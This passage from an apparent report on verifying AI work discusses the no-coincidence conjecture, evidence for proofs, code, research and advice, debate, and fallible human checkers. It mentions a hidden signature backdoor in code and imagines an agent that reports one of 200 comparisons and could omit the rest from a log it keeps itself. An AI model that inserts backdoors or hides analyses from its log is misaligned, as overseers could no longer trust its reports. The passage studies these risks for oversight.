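The center went through two earlier versions of the conjecture. The first, about circuits that output 1 on every input, was precise but missed its point, because a verifier could have satisfied it by running the circuit on a few random inputs and ignoring the advice. Nobody has proved or refuted the current version. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose stating the conjecture for very wide random networks instead, whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent if their units average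 zero. During 2025 the center turned to a more concrete goal, predicting a network's outputs better than random sampling does, which it explains in its post *Competing with sampling* (2025).

### What different kinds of work can offer

| Kind of work | Evidence the producer can supply | What a person still has to judge | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A Lean proof | The formal statement, its novelty and its importance | Ten results in August 2026, and about 42% of the main results in October's release |
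| Code with a specification | A proof that the code meets it | Whether the specification covers everything that matters | A few small, critical programs |
| Code without one | Tests, and comparison with an older version | Behavior that the tests miss | Bun's port passed over a million assertions and had 19 known regressions |
| Empirical research | Data, code and a log of every analysis | Whether the data are sound and the log is complete | Theorems for stable arguments, and debates on short questions |
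| Advice | Reasons that the person can check one at a time | Most of it | Mainly theory |

Proofs about code can rule out the signature backdoor from 2022. If the specification fixes the output for every input, a program that behaves differently when it sees a secret signature doesn't meet it, so there can be no valid proof that it does. But such proofs take a lot of work. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that proving the correctness of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C code. At that rate Bun would need around 18 million lines of proof, although AI systems may make proofs much easier to write. If a system is small enough that every state it can reach can be explored, a program called a model checker can verify it automatically. *iSMC* (2026) adds an interactive proof so that a separate verifier can confirm the model checker's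 result.

For code without a specification, debate could reduce how much a person has to read. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one AI system writes a change to a program and another claims that a function returns the wrong value. The two systems narrow their dispute to one call to an outside library, and then to which version of that library the live system runs. A person can look that up in a minute without understanding the rest of the change. But the second system has to identify the right function first.

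In empirical research, a log of every analysis would show that an agent ran 200 comparisons and reported only one. The log is convincing only if the operator's software keeps it, because an agent that writes its own log could leave out the other 199. Rerunning the code on the same data would confirm the calculations, but not that the data are accurate.

Advice is the hardest case, because the person who asks for it is also the checker. Interactive proofs usually assume that the checker carries out every test exactly, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows for a person who makes mistakes. These mistakes can carry over from one check to the next. A patient who has misunderstood the first explanation of a treatment may judge the next nine explanations by the same misunderstanding, in which case ten checks give little more assurance than one.
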